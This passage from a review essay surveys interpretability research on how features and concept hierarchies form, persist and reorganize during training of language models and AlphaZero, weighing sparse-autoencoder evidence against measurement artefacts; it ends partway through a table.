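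Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would persist, using six measurements of how they fired. Given one feature that would persist and one that would not, their classifier ranked the pair correctly about four times in five. But persistent features are so rare that only 4 of its 37 most confident choices in the smaller model were right. That is still about nine times the rate expected by chance, which suggests that a feature's early firing pattern carries some information about whether it will persist.

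By the end of training, 64% of the active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one were nested under persistent features, up from 31% and 23% at step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues describe the persistent features as a scaffold around which the later ones develop. One of the broadest persistent features fires on words that open a sentence, such as "However" and "If", and the features nested under it include one for words like "leader" and "partner". The scaffold is therefore not a concept hierarchy in the sense of "animal" containing "dog". Stecher and colleagues acknowledge that almost all of the links between persistent features and those nested under them reflect shared contexts. These links resemble the false parents that Cao and colleagues found when they relied on overlapping firing alone.

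### What happens when researchers remove the early features

If later concepts depend on the early features, removing those features should harm the model more than removing others. Stecher and colleagues switched off all the persistent features in a finished model at once and measured how much the prediction error rose. They repeated this with a similar number of broad features that had not persisted, and with a group of "leaf" features, which contain no others. The table gives the increases in nats, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

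| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaf | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

An increase of 0.90 nats means the model typically assigns the correct token about two-fifths of the probability it did before. In both models, removing the persistent features harmed performance the most.

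In the smaller model, though, the confidence intervals for persistent and non-persistent broad features overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance. A confidence interval for the difference itself would be a better test.

The result for the persistent features is much clearer in the larger model. But in that model, removing leaf features did more damage than removing broad features that had not persisted. If a feature mattered because many others were nested under it, removing the broad features should have done more damage. Persistence may still matter, but a feature's place in the hierarchy does not reliably show how much the model depends on it.

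The most serious weakness is that, in the smaller model, the persistent features with the larger effect on error were the ones that Stecher and colleagues could not label with reasonable confidence. Removing these 19 features raised the error by 0.91 nats, although the interval was very wide (0.06 to 2.55). Most of them responded to fragments of text encoding, such as the symbol that a computer displays when it cannot read a character. Removing the 32 features that they could label, which included ones for word endings, legal boilerplate and sentence openers, raised the error by only 0.001 nats.

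The other 32 features also formed early and lasted, so Stecher and colleagues say that their findings about the scaffold hold even without the encoding features. This is true of persistence, but these figures give no sign that the smaller model depends especially on those 32. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some early text-processing features remain important, but not that early concepts support later ones.

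### Features that move between layers

A feature can also persist while moving to a different layer. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features across the layers of a vision transformer, an image-recognition network with a design similar to a language model's. They trained a 12-layer network for 300 epochs to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and trained sparse autoencoders on its layers at many points during training. To decide whether a feature was present at another layer or point in training, they checked whether the same images activated it most strongly.

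Järve and colleagues define migration as a shift of more than one layer in where a feature is easiest to detect. Most migration happened early in training and went towards the input, with an average shift of about 2.5 layers in the regions where migration was most common. Movement towards the output was rare, affecting at most about 4% of the features from any one layer and epoch. The deeper layers settled first. Some features from the early layers lasted through much of training without settling in any one layer.

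Järve and colleagues' method makes persistence easier to find because it scores each feature in two ways and keeps the higher score. One of those scores is the best match among all the features at the other layer. They also leave repeat training runs to later work. Still, the result matters for anyone who studies a single layer, since a feature that seems to vanish may have moved to another.

Pythia-160M is a possible case. In the last of the four layers that Stecher and colleagues studied, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's overall error continued to fall. Training the sparse autoencoder on ten times as much data recovered only one more feature, so undertraining the autoencoder does not explain the drop. Stecher and colleagues found that the layer's activity had collapsed into a few dimensions closely tied to the choice of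 the next token. The missing features may have remained available in earlier layers, or the model may no longer have needed them.

As with probes, what researchers find in a layer's activations may not affect the model's predictions. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, studied this in seven language models, at eight checkpoints and six layers each. They split activations into components using four standard methods, then looked for a small subset of components that could replace the full set.

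Bernas and colleagues found that keeping 6.6% of the components typically left the models' predictions almost unchanged, with accuracy falling by 0.8 percentage points. When they instead chose components to reproduce the activations themselves, they kept 73%. A large part of a layer's activity can therefore persist or disappear with little effect on what the model predicts. The pattern over training and across layers differed between models.

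Bernas and colleagues also tested whether components from earlier checkpoints could replace activations in the finished model, after training a map to translate between the two. Accuracy fell by only 2.7 percentage points. This is weak evidence that early components survive, because the translated activations were no closer to the real ones than a constant average would have been. The trained map may also explain part of the retained accuracy.

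### Two answers to whether a feature persisted

Ge and colleagues found that features rotate more slowly after the near-right-angle turn at about step 1,000, and that their final directions still noticeably resemble their directions just after the turn. Stecher and colleagues found that directions settle much later than firing patterns. At step 1,000, the firing patterns of their persistent features were already close to their final form, but the directions were little better than random and kept changing for most of training.

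A feature can keep the same firing pattern while its direction changes completely. As an invented two-dimensional example, suppose a "dog" feature fires on the same 100 tokens at step 1,000 and at the end of training, but writes its signal along (1, 0) at step 1,000 and along (0, 1) at the end. The correlation between its two firing patterns is 1, and the cosine similarity between its two directions is 0. The feature therefore persists by the first measure but not by the second.

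The model still works because a later layer that responded to (1, 0) now responds to (0, 1). If someone moved "dog" back to (1, 0) in the finished model, this layer would receive no "dog" signal. If (1, 0) had since come to represent the past tense, the change would also mark every mention of a dog as a past-tense verb.

Stecher and colleagues ran this kind of test by giving each persistent feature its direction from step 1,000 and leaving the rest of the finished model unchanged. The error rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than when they removed the features. Stray signals like the false past tense could explain why using the old directions was no better than removing the features. The test shows that the finished model cannot use the early directions, but they may have worked well at step 1,000, when the layers reading them were also different.

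The finding that firing patterns settle first also depends partly on how researchers identify features. Both methods match features by firing pattern, so they would tend to miss a feature that kept its direction while its firing pattern changed. Researchers could check for this by matching features by direction and measuring how well their firing patterns persist. This would be difficult before step 1,000 because of the near-right-angle turn at that step, but it should be possible afterwards, when directions rotate more slowly.

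Whether an old probe still works depends on a feature's direction, but the feature's firing pattern is a better guide to whether concepts have been reorganized. The firing pattern doesn't show which inferences a concept supports, though. In Pythia-160M, removing the persistent features did increasing damage over most of training, although their firing patterns had barely changed since step 1,000. The model was making more use of the same groupings. An early concept can therefore keep covering the same things while its role in the model's thinking changes, as with the naturalists' familiar groups after Darwin.

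## The view that the change lies in the measuring tools

Whether a feature appears to persist can depend on how researchers compare it. A sceptic can go further and argue that most apparent reorganization comes from the measuring tools rather than the model. Researchers often infer a model's concepts from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but the dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's size, its random starting weights, and how strongly its training discourages active features. If these affect the dictionary as much as the choice of checkpoint does, a difference between two dictionaries is weak evidence that the model changed.

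### Different dictionaries from one model

The simplest test is to train two autoencoders on the same activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights and kept the data in the same order. They paired the two autoencoders' features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest overall similarity. A pair counted as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the features' directions and between their encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires.

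By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its partner in the other dictionary fired on short fragments inside longer words. If the two Pythia dictionaries had come from different checkpoints, a researcher could have reported that 58% of the features had been replaced, even though retraining the autoencoder at a single checkpoint would have given the same result.

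Nobody knows the true list of features in a language model, so *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) used artificial data built from 256 known features in 64 dimensions. All 200 autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full list. Only 0.42% of the possible matches reached the required cosine similarity of 0.95, and doubling the training time in one setting barely helped. The study had more features active at once than many similar experiments and used a basic type of autoencoder, so newer ones may do better.

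### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary has room for finer distinctions, so a single "math" feature in a small dictionary may be split into separate "algebra" and "geometry" features in a larger one. This feature splitting looks just like differentiation, but the model has not changed. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in Gemma 2 2B in *A is for Absorption*, where one feature fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L".

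They also described a more misleading error, feature absorption. Suppose a model has one direction for "animal" and another, at right angles to it, for "dog", and every dog token activates both with a strength of 1. A faithful dictionary would use two features for each of these tokens. But a single feature that points halfway between the two directions and fires with a strength of √2 (about 1.41) gives exactly the same activation. Training favours the single feature because it means fewer active features and a total strength of 1.41 instead of 2, so the "animal" feature stops firing on dogs.

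Absorption can make a hierarchy disappear from the measurements. Suppose "animal" fires on 1,000 tokens, including all 100 where "dog" fires. After absorption, "animal" fires only on the other 900, so the share of "dog" tokens it covers falls from 100% to 0%. A researcher who saw a dictionary without absorption at one checkpoint and one with it at the next might conclude that the model no longer classes dogs as animals.

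Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that fired on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short", which had its own feature. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for "S" when asked for the word's first letter. After they took the "starts with S" direction out of that feature, removing the feature had little effect. The model still had the general concept for "short", but the dictionary had stored it in the word's own feature instead of the general one.

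Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. In a toy model with four features, the autoencoder recovered all four when they fired independently. It failed to recover them correctly when one feature fired only if another did, the pattern that defines a parent and child. These autoencoders are therefore least reliable for the relationships that make up a hierarchy.

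### Why perfect reconstruction does not identify features

Suppose that two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that a token's activation is (3, 1). The features then have strengths of 3 and 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). With strengths of 2.83 and 1.41, these features also add up to (3, 1):

2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) + 1.41 × (0.71, −0.71) ≈ (3, 1)

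Both descriptions are exact, so reconstruction error cannot show which pair of features the model uses.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give the general argument for a linear autoencoder, a simpler relative of the sparse kind. If the columns of W are the feature directions and Q is a rotation, the rotated directions are W′ = WQ. The reconstruction depends only on WWᵀ, which the rotation leaves unchanged:

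W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

A sparse autoencoder has less freedom, because it is trained to use few features. If most tokens activate only one of the two original features, representing a token takes one feature with the original axes but usually two with the rotated ones. Training for sparsity helps less when many features lie in the same plane. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a plane. Autoencoders with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

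### Comparing dictionaries without one-to-one matches

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that how similar two features are in direction does not constrain how similar their firing patterns are, or vice versa, even when reconstruction is perfect. Two features with the same direction could never fire together if one represents weak signals along that direction and the other represents strong ones. Two features at right angles could also always fire together with the same strength.

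They propose comparing whole dictionaries with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each feature gets a weight, which is its average squared firing strength as a share of the dictionary's total. A program then moves the weight of the features in one dictionary onto those in the other. Moving weight between features that fire alike is cheap. The total cost is

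D = Σ *c*ⱼₖ*P*ⱼₖ, where *c*ⱼₖ = 2(1 − ρⱼₖ)

*P*ⱼₖ is the weight moved from feature *j* to feature *k*, and the sum runs over all pairs. ρⱼₖ is the similarity of their firing patterns, from 0 (they never fire together) to 1 (they always fire in proportion). The program must use up each feature's weight exactly. Suvorikova and colleagues also add a term that spreads the weight slightly, but the example below omits it.

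Here is the cheapest plan for the absorbed "dog" feature above:

| From the faithful dictionary | To the absorbed dictionary | Share of total weight | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Animal, except dogs | 81.8% | 0.10 |
| Animal | Dog, with "animal" absorbed | 9.1% | 1.37 |
| Dog | Dog, with "animal" absorbed | 9.1% | 0 |

The plan sends a tenth of the "animal" feature's weight to the new "dog" feature, which is exactly the fraction absorbed, so it describes what happened better than a one-to-one match would. But the total cost is about 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 2, even though both dictionaries describe the same model perfectly. A cost above zero between two checkpoints therefore does not by itself show that the model changed.

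In a small model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues compared two features, one from each of two seeds, that both fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of one feature's weight to the other, but that made up only 54.76% of the other's weight, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether they are the same feature. The plan also depends on the texts used, and a large overlap does not show that two features mean the same thing or affect the output in the same way.

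### Lost concepts and artificial jumps

Instead of matching dictionaries across checkpoints, researchers could train a single dictionary on the finished model and apply it to every earlier checkpoint. But this dictionary has no features for concepts that the model lost during training. If an early "dog or wolf" concept split in two, researchers would see "dog" and "wolf" grow but wouldn't see the original concept disappear, so training would seem only to add concepts.

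Gupte and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the dictionary is older than the model. They trained Pythia-160M for five generations, each on text written by the previous one, and compared these models with a control series trained on real text. With each generation, the original dictionary fit the models trained on generated text worse relative to the controls. Training the dictionary further largely repaired its reconstruction. Probes that used all its features also recovered, but probes that used only the few most informative ones still did worse than in the control series. A poor fit is therefore a useful warning that the model has changed, but some concepts may no longer have their own feature even when the fit is good.

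Scoring can also make gradual change look sudden. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70%, its chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to just 2.8%. If the chance for each token then rises to 90%, the chance of a correct answer rises to 35%.

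Hierarchies have the same problem whenever researchers use a cut-off. If they require 90% coverage for a parent and child, a rise from 89% to 91% adds a new link to the tree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes this kind of score as *A* = P(*Z* > τ), where *Z* changes smoothly and τ is the cut-off.

Later work only partly supports Schaeffer and colleagues. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an analysis of thousands of models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two exams began to improve only once a model's overall error fell below a certain level, even when performance was measured by the probability the model gave to the correct answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models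 trained on addition from different random seeds fell into two groups even under a continuous score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that metrics explain some jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in mechanism.

### What a steady probe score can hide

Measuring tools can also miss changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) compared probe scores with a measure of how strongly training is acting on a concept. It used 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B and 12 concepts, mostly linguistic ones such as part of speech.

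At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to find the directions that carry a concept. They then calculated how the model's prediction error would respond to small changes in its activations (the gradient), and what share π of this sensitivity lay along the concept's directions. For *k* directions out of *d*, a random choice would capture *k*/*d* on average, so they computed

engagement = log₂[π ÷ (*k*/*d*)]

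For part of speech in Pythia-410M, *k* is 15 and *d* is 1,024, so the expected share is about 1.5%. A share of 2.9% would give an engagement of 1. Wang and colleagues then subtracted the engagement of a control probe, trained on labels assigned to words at random, and called the result Concept Energy.

Probe scores usually rose steadily and levelled off, but Concept Energy peaked more than once in about 45% of cases, counting each concept in each layer separately. Training may have returned to a concept that seemed, from its probe score, to be already learned. This could mean that the model was reworking the concept, or only that the concept needed regular reinforcement. Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy does not show whether the model uses a concept.

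A simpler result from the same study shows how a probe can mislead by detecting information just as well after its influence on the output has changed. Pythia-410M's predictions came closest to plain token frequencies at step 256, then moved away, but probes could still read token frequency from its activations just as well afterwards.

### How much survives the sceptic's case

Some features reappear across training runs much more reliably than others. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while only about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their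 firing less often. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, as one would expect from the rotation argument.

They then repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable, but automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. A plausible description is therefore poor evidence that a feature is real, and reappearance across seeds is better.

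Better tools can remove some of the problems. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports much more consistent dictionaries when a program optimizes the feature strengths for each activation separately instead of estimating them with a single fixed encoder. A crosscoder trained on many checkpoints, like the one Ge and colleagues used, avoids the matching problem and can represent concepts that the model later lost. But its sparsity penalty could still cause absorption, and a single crosscoder still comes from only one seed.

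The strongest reply to the sceptic is to intervene in the model without using a dictionary. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied five sizes of Pythia, with ten training runs each. In one task, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to predict 9. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and some of the smaller models never learned the task.

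Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after a jump and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The jump therefore reflected a real change inside the model, but the checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so a smooth rise between them would also have looked like a jump.

The sceptic is right that two dictionaries from two checkpoints cannot establish reorganization, but wrong if the claim is that all abrupt change is an artefact. The best evidence against the sceptic concerns attention patterns and skills, though, and not which concepts contain which. A claim that a model has reorganized its concept hierarchy should pass these checks:

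1. **Seeds.** The difference between checkpoints is clearly larger than the difference between several dictionaries trained at the same checkpoint.
2. **Dictionary settings.** The change appears with different dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. If "dog" and "wolf" separate only in the largest dictionary, splitting is the likelier explanation.
3. **Absorption.** When a parent stops firing on a child, researchers test whether the child's feature now carries the parent's direction.
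4. **Coverage of training.** The tools are fitted to early checkpoints as well as late ones, so that lost concepts can appear.
5. **Similarity.** Researchers report direction and firing pattern separately, and measure firing patterns on the same texts throughout.
6. **Continuous scores.** The change is visible without a cut-off, and a claim that it was sudden rests on closely spaced checkpoints.
7. **Null baselines.** The same analysis finds much less structure in a network with random weights, and probes do much better than controls with random labels.
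8. **Repeat training runs.** Models trained from other seeds go through a similar change, even if at a different time.
9. **Intervention.** Editing the model changes its inferences as the new hierarchy predicts. If "whale" has moved from fish to mammal, strengthening "mammal" in the later checkpoint should affect what the model concludes about whales, and the same edit should do much less in the earlier one.

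## Whether broad or narrow concepts come first

The four views differ on the order in which a learner acquires concepts. On the gradual view, a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and in most hierarchies these are the broad distinctions, such as animal against plant. People who think concepts are rebuilt can accept a broad start too, but they expect some broad concepts to form late, when narrower ones merge, as "animal" and "plant" merge into "living thing" in Carey's account. On the view that early concepts persist, the first concepts learned should still be in use at the end of training. The sceptic expects the order to depend on how researchers measure it.

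Studies of language models have found both orders.

### Broad categories first

The clearest result comes from Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, which trained small transformers on an artificial language. Each string contains one word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. Each category has 40 words. P and Q each divide into two middle-level groups of 20, and each of those divides into two local groups of 10. The groups have to match, so only words from local group Q11 can follow words from local group P11.

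Wang and colleagues examined how one network represented the P and Q words every 1,000 training steps. At step 24,000 the words formed two clusters, one for P and one for Q, with no structure inside them. The middle-level groups had separated by step 69,000 and the local groups by step 134,000.

They then trained 100 more networks and measured how much probability each gave, for the last word, to the right category (Q), the right half of Q (the middle-level group) and the right quarter of Q (the local group). An untrained network that guesses evenly gives these about 23%, 12% and 6%. A network that has learned only the broad category gives them 100%, 50% and 25%. The probability for Q rose first, whereas all three would have risen together if the networks had learned the specific pairings directly. This test could not have shown local groups coming first, because the groups are nested and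 the probability for a local group can never exceed the probability for Q.

The networks' early mistakes are better evidence. At step 15,000, one network's 40 most probable words after a P11 word were exactly the 40 Q words, but with the local groups mixed together, so some Q words that had never followed a P11 word in training ranked above others that had. N and P words had never followed one either, but they all ranked below the Q words. A network that stored each pairing separately would not be expected to rank unseen Q words above unseen N words, so this one seems to have learned Q as a category. However, these networks have a single layer and represent each word with only four numbers, which may leave little room for fine distinctions early in training.

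Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, connect this order to the theory of Saxe and colleagues. They start from a table that has a 1 where a word follows a context in the training text and a 0 where it never does. After subtracting each context's average, they split the table into modes. They show that stronger modes emerge first in a simplified model trained to reduce squared error. Language models normally train on a different measure of error, for which the paper has experiments but no proof.

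Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…". It learned the broad classes of animals and plants by epoch 20, but learned finer ones, such as organisms that live in water, only between epochs 40 and 200. The result is less clear for ordinary text, where a single mode often matches no concept that people would recognize. The researchers had to combine five to seven of the strongest modes to find groups such as past-tense verbs. A network can therefore learn strong modes first without learning "animal" before "dog".

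### Narrow features first

Researchers who track individual features in larger models tend to find the opposite order. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of three models with about 1 billion parameters each (Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM). They chose checkpoints at which the models' grammar or activations were changing. For Pythia, these came after 128 million tokens (roughly step 64), 1 billion (roughly step 500), 4 billion (roughly step 2,000) and 286 billion (the end of training). Between the first and third checkpoints, Pythia's accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90%.

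Bayazit and colleagues wanted to know which features this ability depended on at each checkpoint. They estimated how much switching off a feature would shift the model from the correct verb towards the wrong one, and called this the feature's indirect effect (IE). They then compared the sizes of the effects across checkpoints:

relative indirect effect at a checkpoint = |IE at that checkpoint| ÷ sum of |IE| over all the checkpoints compared

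If a feature's effects at three checkpoints were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these would also be its relative effects, because they add up to 1. The measure shows when a feature mattered most, but not how much it mattered compared with other features. These are some of the features they found in Pythia:

| What the feature fires on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
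| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular words and fragments mattered most early in training. Features for whole grammatical classes became more important later, and this shift continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

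However, the measure shows when a feature influences one task, which may be long after the feature forms. Pythia may well have distinguished prepositions from other words before it used that distinction to choose verbs. Bayazit and colleagues also labelled the features by hand, which they acknowledge is partly subjective, and they found features from very early checkpoints especially hard to interpret.

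In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) found a similar order in a Japanese–English model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240. At step 100, the features fired on apparently unrelated fragments. At step 10,000, many features each fired on a single word, such as "known" or the Japanese word for equipment. By the end, one feature fired on definitions of terms in both languages, and another on descriptions of a substance's smell, colour or state.

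Inaba and colleagues judged the abstractness of only 100 of the 32,768 features at each checkpoint, by hand, so their percentages could easily be off by up to 10 points. They sorted all the features by language automatically. Features that fired on both Japanese and English were common at first, became rarer and then became common again. The early ones were mostly noise, so only the later rise suggests that the model was forming concepts shared by the two languages. Because the autoencoders were separate, the results also don't show whether particular Japanese and English features merged or new shared ones appeared beside them.

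BLOOM's features also became more widely shared. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten features that mattered most for verb agreement in each language at three checkpoints. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the ones Hindi did share were for punctuation and brackets. Some shared features were present early, including one that fired on words such as "who" and "que" in five languages and mattered about equally at all three checkpoints.

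### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what "broad" means. In the artificial language, Q is broad because it contains Q11, as "animal" contains "dog". In Bayazit and colleagues' study, a feature for nouns formed from verbs is abstract because it responds to many different words that have something in common. The fragment "ans" is not a subcategory of those nouns the way dogs are a subcategory of animals. All the findings above could therefore be true of a single model that separates nouns from verbs early on, relies on features for particular fragments when choosing a verb, and later relies on features for subtler classes.

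The tools may also miss an early broad stage. People usually name a feature by looking for a word or meaning shared by the texts on which it fires most strongly. If a feature fired on nearly all nouns, those texts might look unrelated, and a person could call the feature uninterpretable. Some of the "noise" at step 100 of the Japanese–English model could be broad features like this, although nobody has shown that. Stecher and colleagues did find broad features in Pythia at step 1,000. Ge and colleagues found only a modest correlation (*r* = 0.31) between how complex a feature is and how late it appears, so any simple order could have many exceptions.

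The apparent order in which models learn word forms and meanings depends even more on the measure. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, tested when Pythia began to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". The preference began to grow by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion. The models' representations of words started to approach their final directions only well after 1 billion tokens, and settled after 100 billion. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn word forms before meanings. But they measure meaning by similarity to the final checkpoint, and a model can group words by meaning long before their representations reach their final directions.

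Data can also change the order. In the earlier four-item example, each item had one property of its own, and the network learned the animal–plant distinction at 3.0τ and the canary–salmon distinction at 4.6τ. If each item had six properties of its own instead, the modes for these distinctions would have strengths √8 and √6, and the network would learn them at 2.0τ and 2.2τ, with the broad distinction only slightly ahead. Words in real text have many patterns of use that are specific to them, so broad and narrow distinctions could easily emerge at almost the same time.

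Frequency also matters. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a model on four classes, two that appeared in many contexts and two that appeared in only one each. The model learned to separate the common classes first, even though no class contained another. However, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports that across 1,270 measures, the frequency of a concept's name did not predict when models acquired the concept. "Active voice", for example, came late even though its words are common. People write in the active voice far more often than they name it, so this result leaves open whether the frequency of examples matters.

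Children show a similar difference between concepts and names. Experiments suggest that infants can tell animals from vehicles before they can distinguish similar kinds of animal, yet children usually say "dog" before "animal", probably in part because adults say "dog" to them much more often. Children may also use a word more broadly at first than adults do. *Lexical Consensus* (2026), a study of word learning in artificial agents, notes that a child may use one label for many vehicles before refining it. A researcher who recorded only which words a child said would therefore conclude that narrow concepts came first, but might conclude the reverse after recording what the child applied them to.

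### Verbs in children and language models

Researchers who study how children learn grammar have a similar dispute. Some think children start with phrases they have heard and gradually generalize from them, since young children often use a verb only with nouns they have heard it with. Others think children form general rules early, and point to mistakes such as "you can't happy me", which no adult would have taught them.

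In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) looked for these two patterns in GPT-2. They compared the words it predicted after "to the" in sentences with verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", and verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". Predictions for the two classes began to differ about 50 training steps before predictions for verbs within a class did. For two other classes, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", both differences began to appear at the same time.

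GPT-2 also learned constructions in a consistent order across three training runs. Before step 100, it began to distinguish verbs that need an object from those that do not. It began to learn the verb classes after step 100, and relative clauses, as in "the person that they sold the land to", mostly around or after step 1,000. According to Jian and Manning, this matches the order expected in children, but they compared it with theories of how children learn rather than with the ages at which children master each construction. They also note that GPT-2 might just learn more common constructions first. It began to learn relative clauses, the broadest generalization, at different times for different verbs, typically at step 950 for verbs like "speak" and step 1,900 for verbs like "give".

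Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that the order of these changes cannot reveal how a model learns. They simulated learners that estimate each verb's habits only from examples of that verb, so the learners have no general knowledge of verb classes. After *n* examples of a verb, such a learner gives a word the probability

(*count* + *k*) / (*n* + *kV*)

where *count* is how often the word has followed the verb, *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary (1,000 here), and *k* controls how slowly the learner changes its estimates. With *k* = 0.001, a single example raises a word's probability from 0.1% to 50%. With *k* = 1, it raises it only to 0.2%.

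When *k* was 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of simulations. When *k* was 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70% and differences between individual verbs in 17%. This happens because Jian and Manning's two tests use different criteria. The test for classes checks only whether verbs are closer to members of their own class than to members of the other, however small the distances are. The test for individual verbs requires the distances within a class to exceed a fixed threshold. A learner that changes slowly can therefore pass the test for classes well before the test for individual verbs.

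Houghton and Kapatsinski accept that GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first. They also doubt that knowledge of abstractions and knowledge of individual words can be cleanly separated in a neural network, because part of what the network learns about "give" is what "give" has in common with "sell". Their objection is weaker against Wang and colleagues' study, since the mistakes of learners that treated every word separately would not stay within the right broad category.

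### What AlphaZero learned about chess

A language model learns from human writing, so it might pick up a human order of learning concepts from its data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) followed it over a million training steps. They trained probes at every layer to read human chess concepts, ranging from whether a player has two bishops to the overall score that another chess program, Stockfish 8, gives a position.

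Many of the probes began to improve around step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. The probe for Stockfish's overall score improved mostly between steps 16,000 and 128,000. McGrath and colleagues also used the human concepts to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation of positions. Early in training, the evaluation depended mainly on material, the value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way.

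This order seems to run from simple to complex, which is different from broad to narrow. Material is easy to count, while king safety depends on the positions of many pieces. People often learn chess in a similar order, but when McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's opening play with centuries of recorded human games, they found both similarities and clear differences, and concluded that AlphaZero did not repeat human history. The two independent training runs had more in common with each other, which suggests that the game and the training method at least partly shape the order.

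After about step 100,000, the probe for Stockfish's measure of material imbalance became less accurate in AlphaZero's later layers, which hints that training did more than add knowledge. AlphaZero may have started to evaluate material differently, or it may have encoded the same information in a way that a simple probe could not read. Probes also cover only concepts that people have named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found patterns in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, and the timeline of human concepts cannot show when AlphaZero learned them.

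### From order to reorganization

Whether a change counts as reorganization depends on what happens to the earlier concepts, and either order allows both outcomes.

| Order | Earlier concepts remain | Earlier concepts disappear |
|---|---|---|
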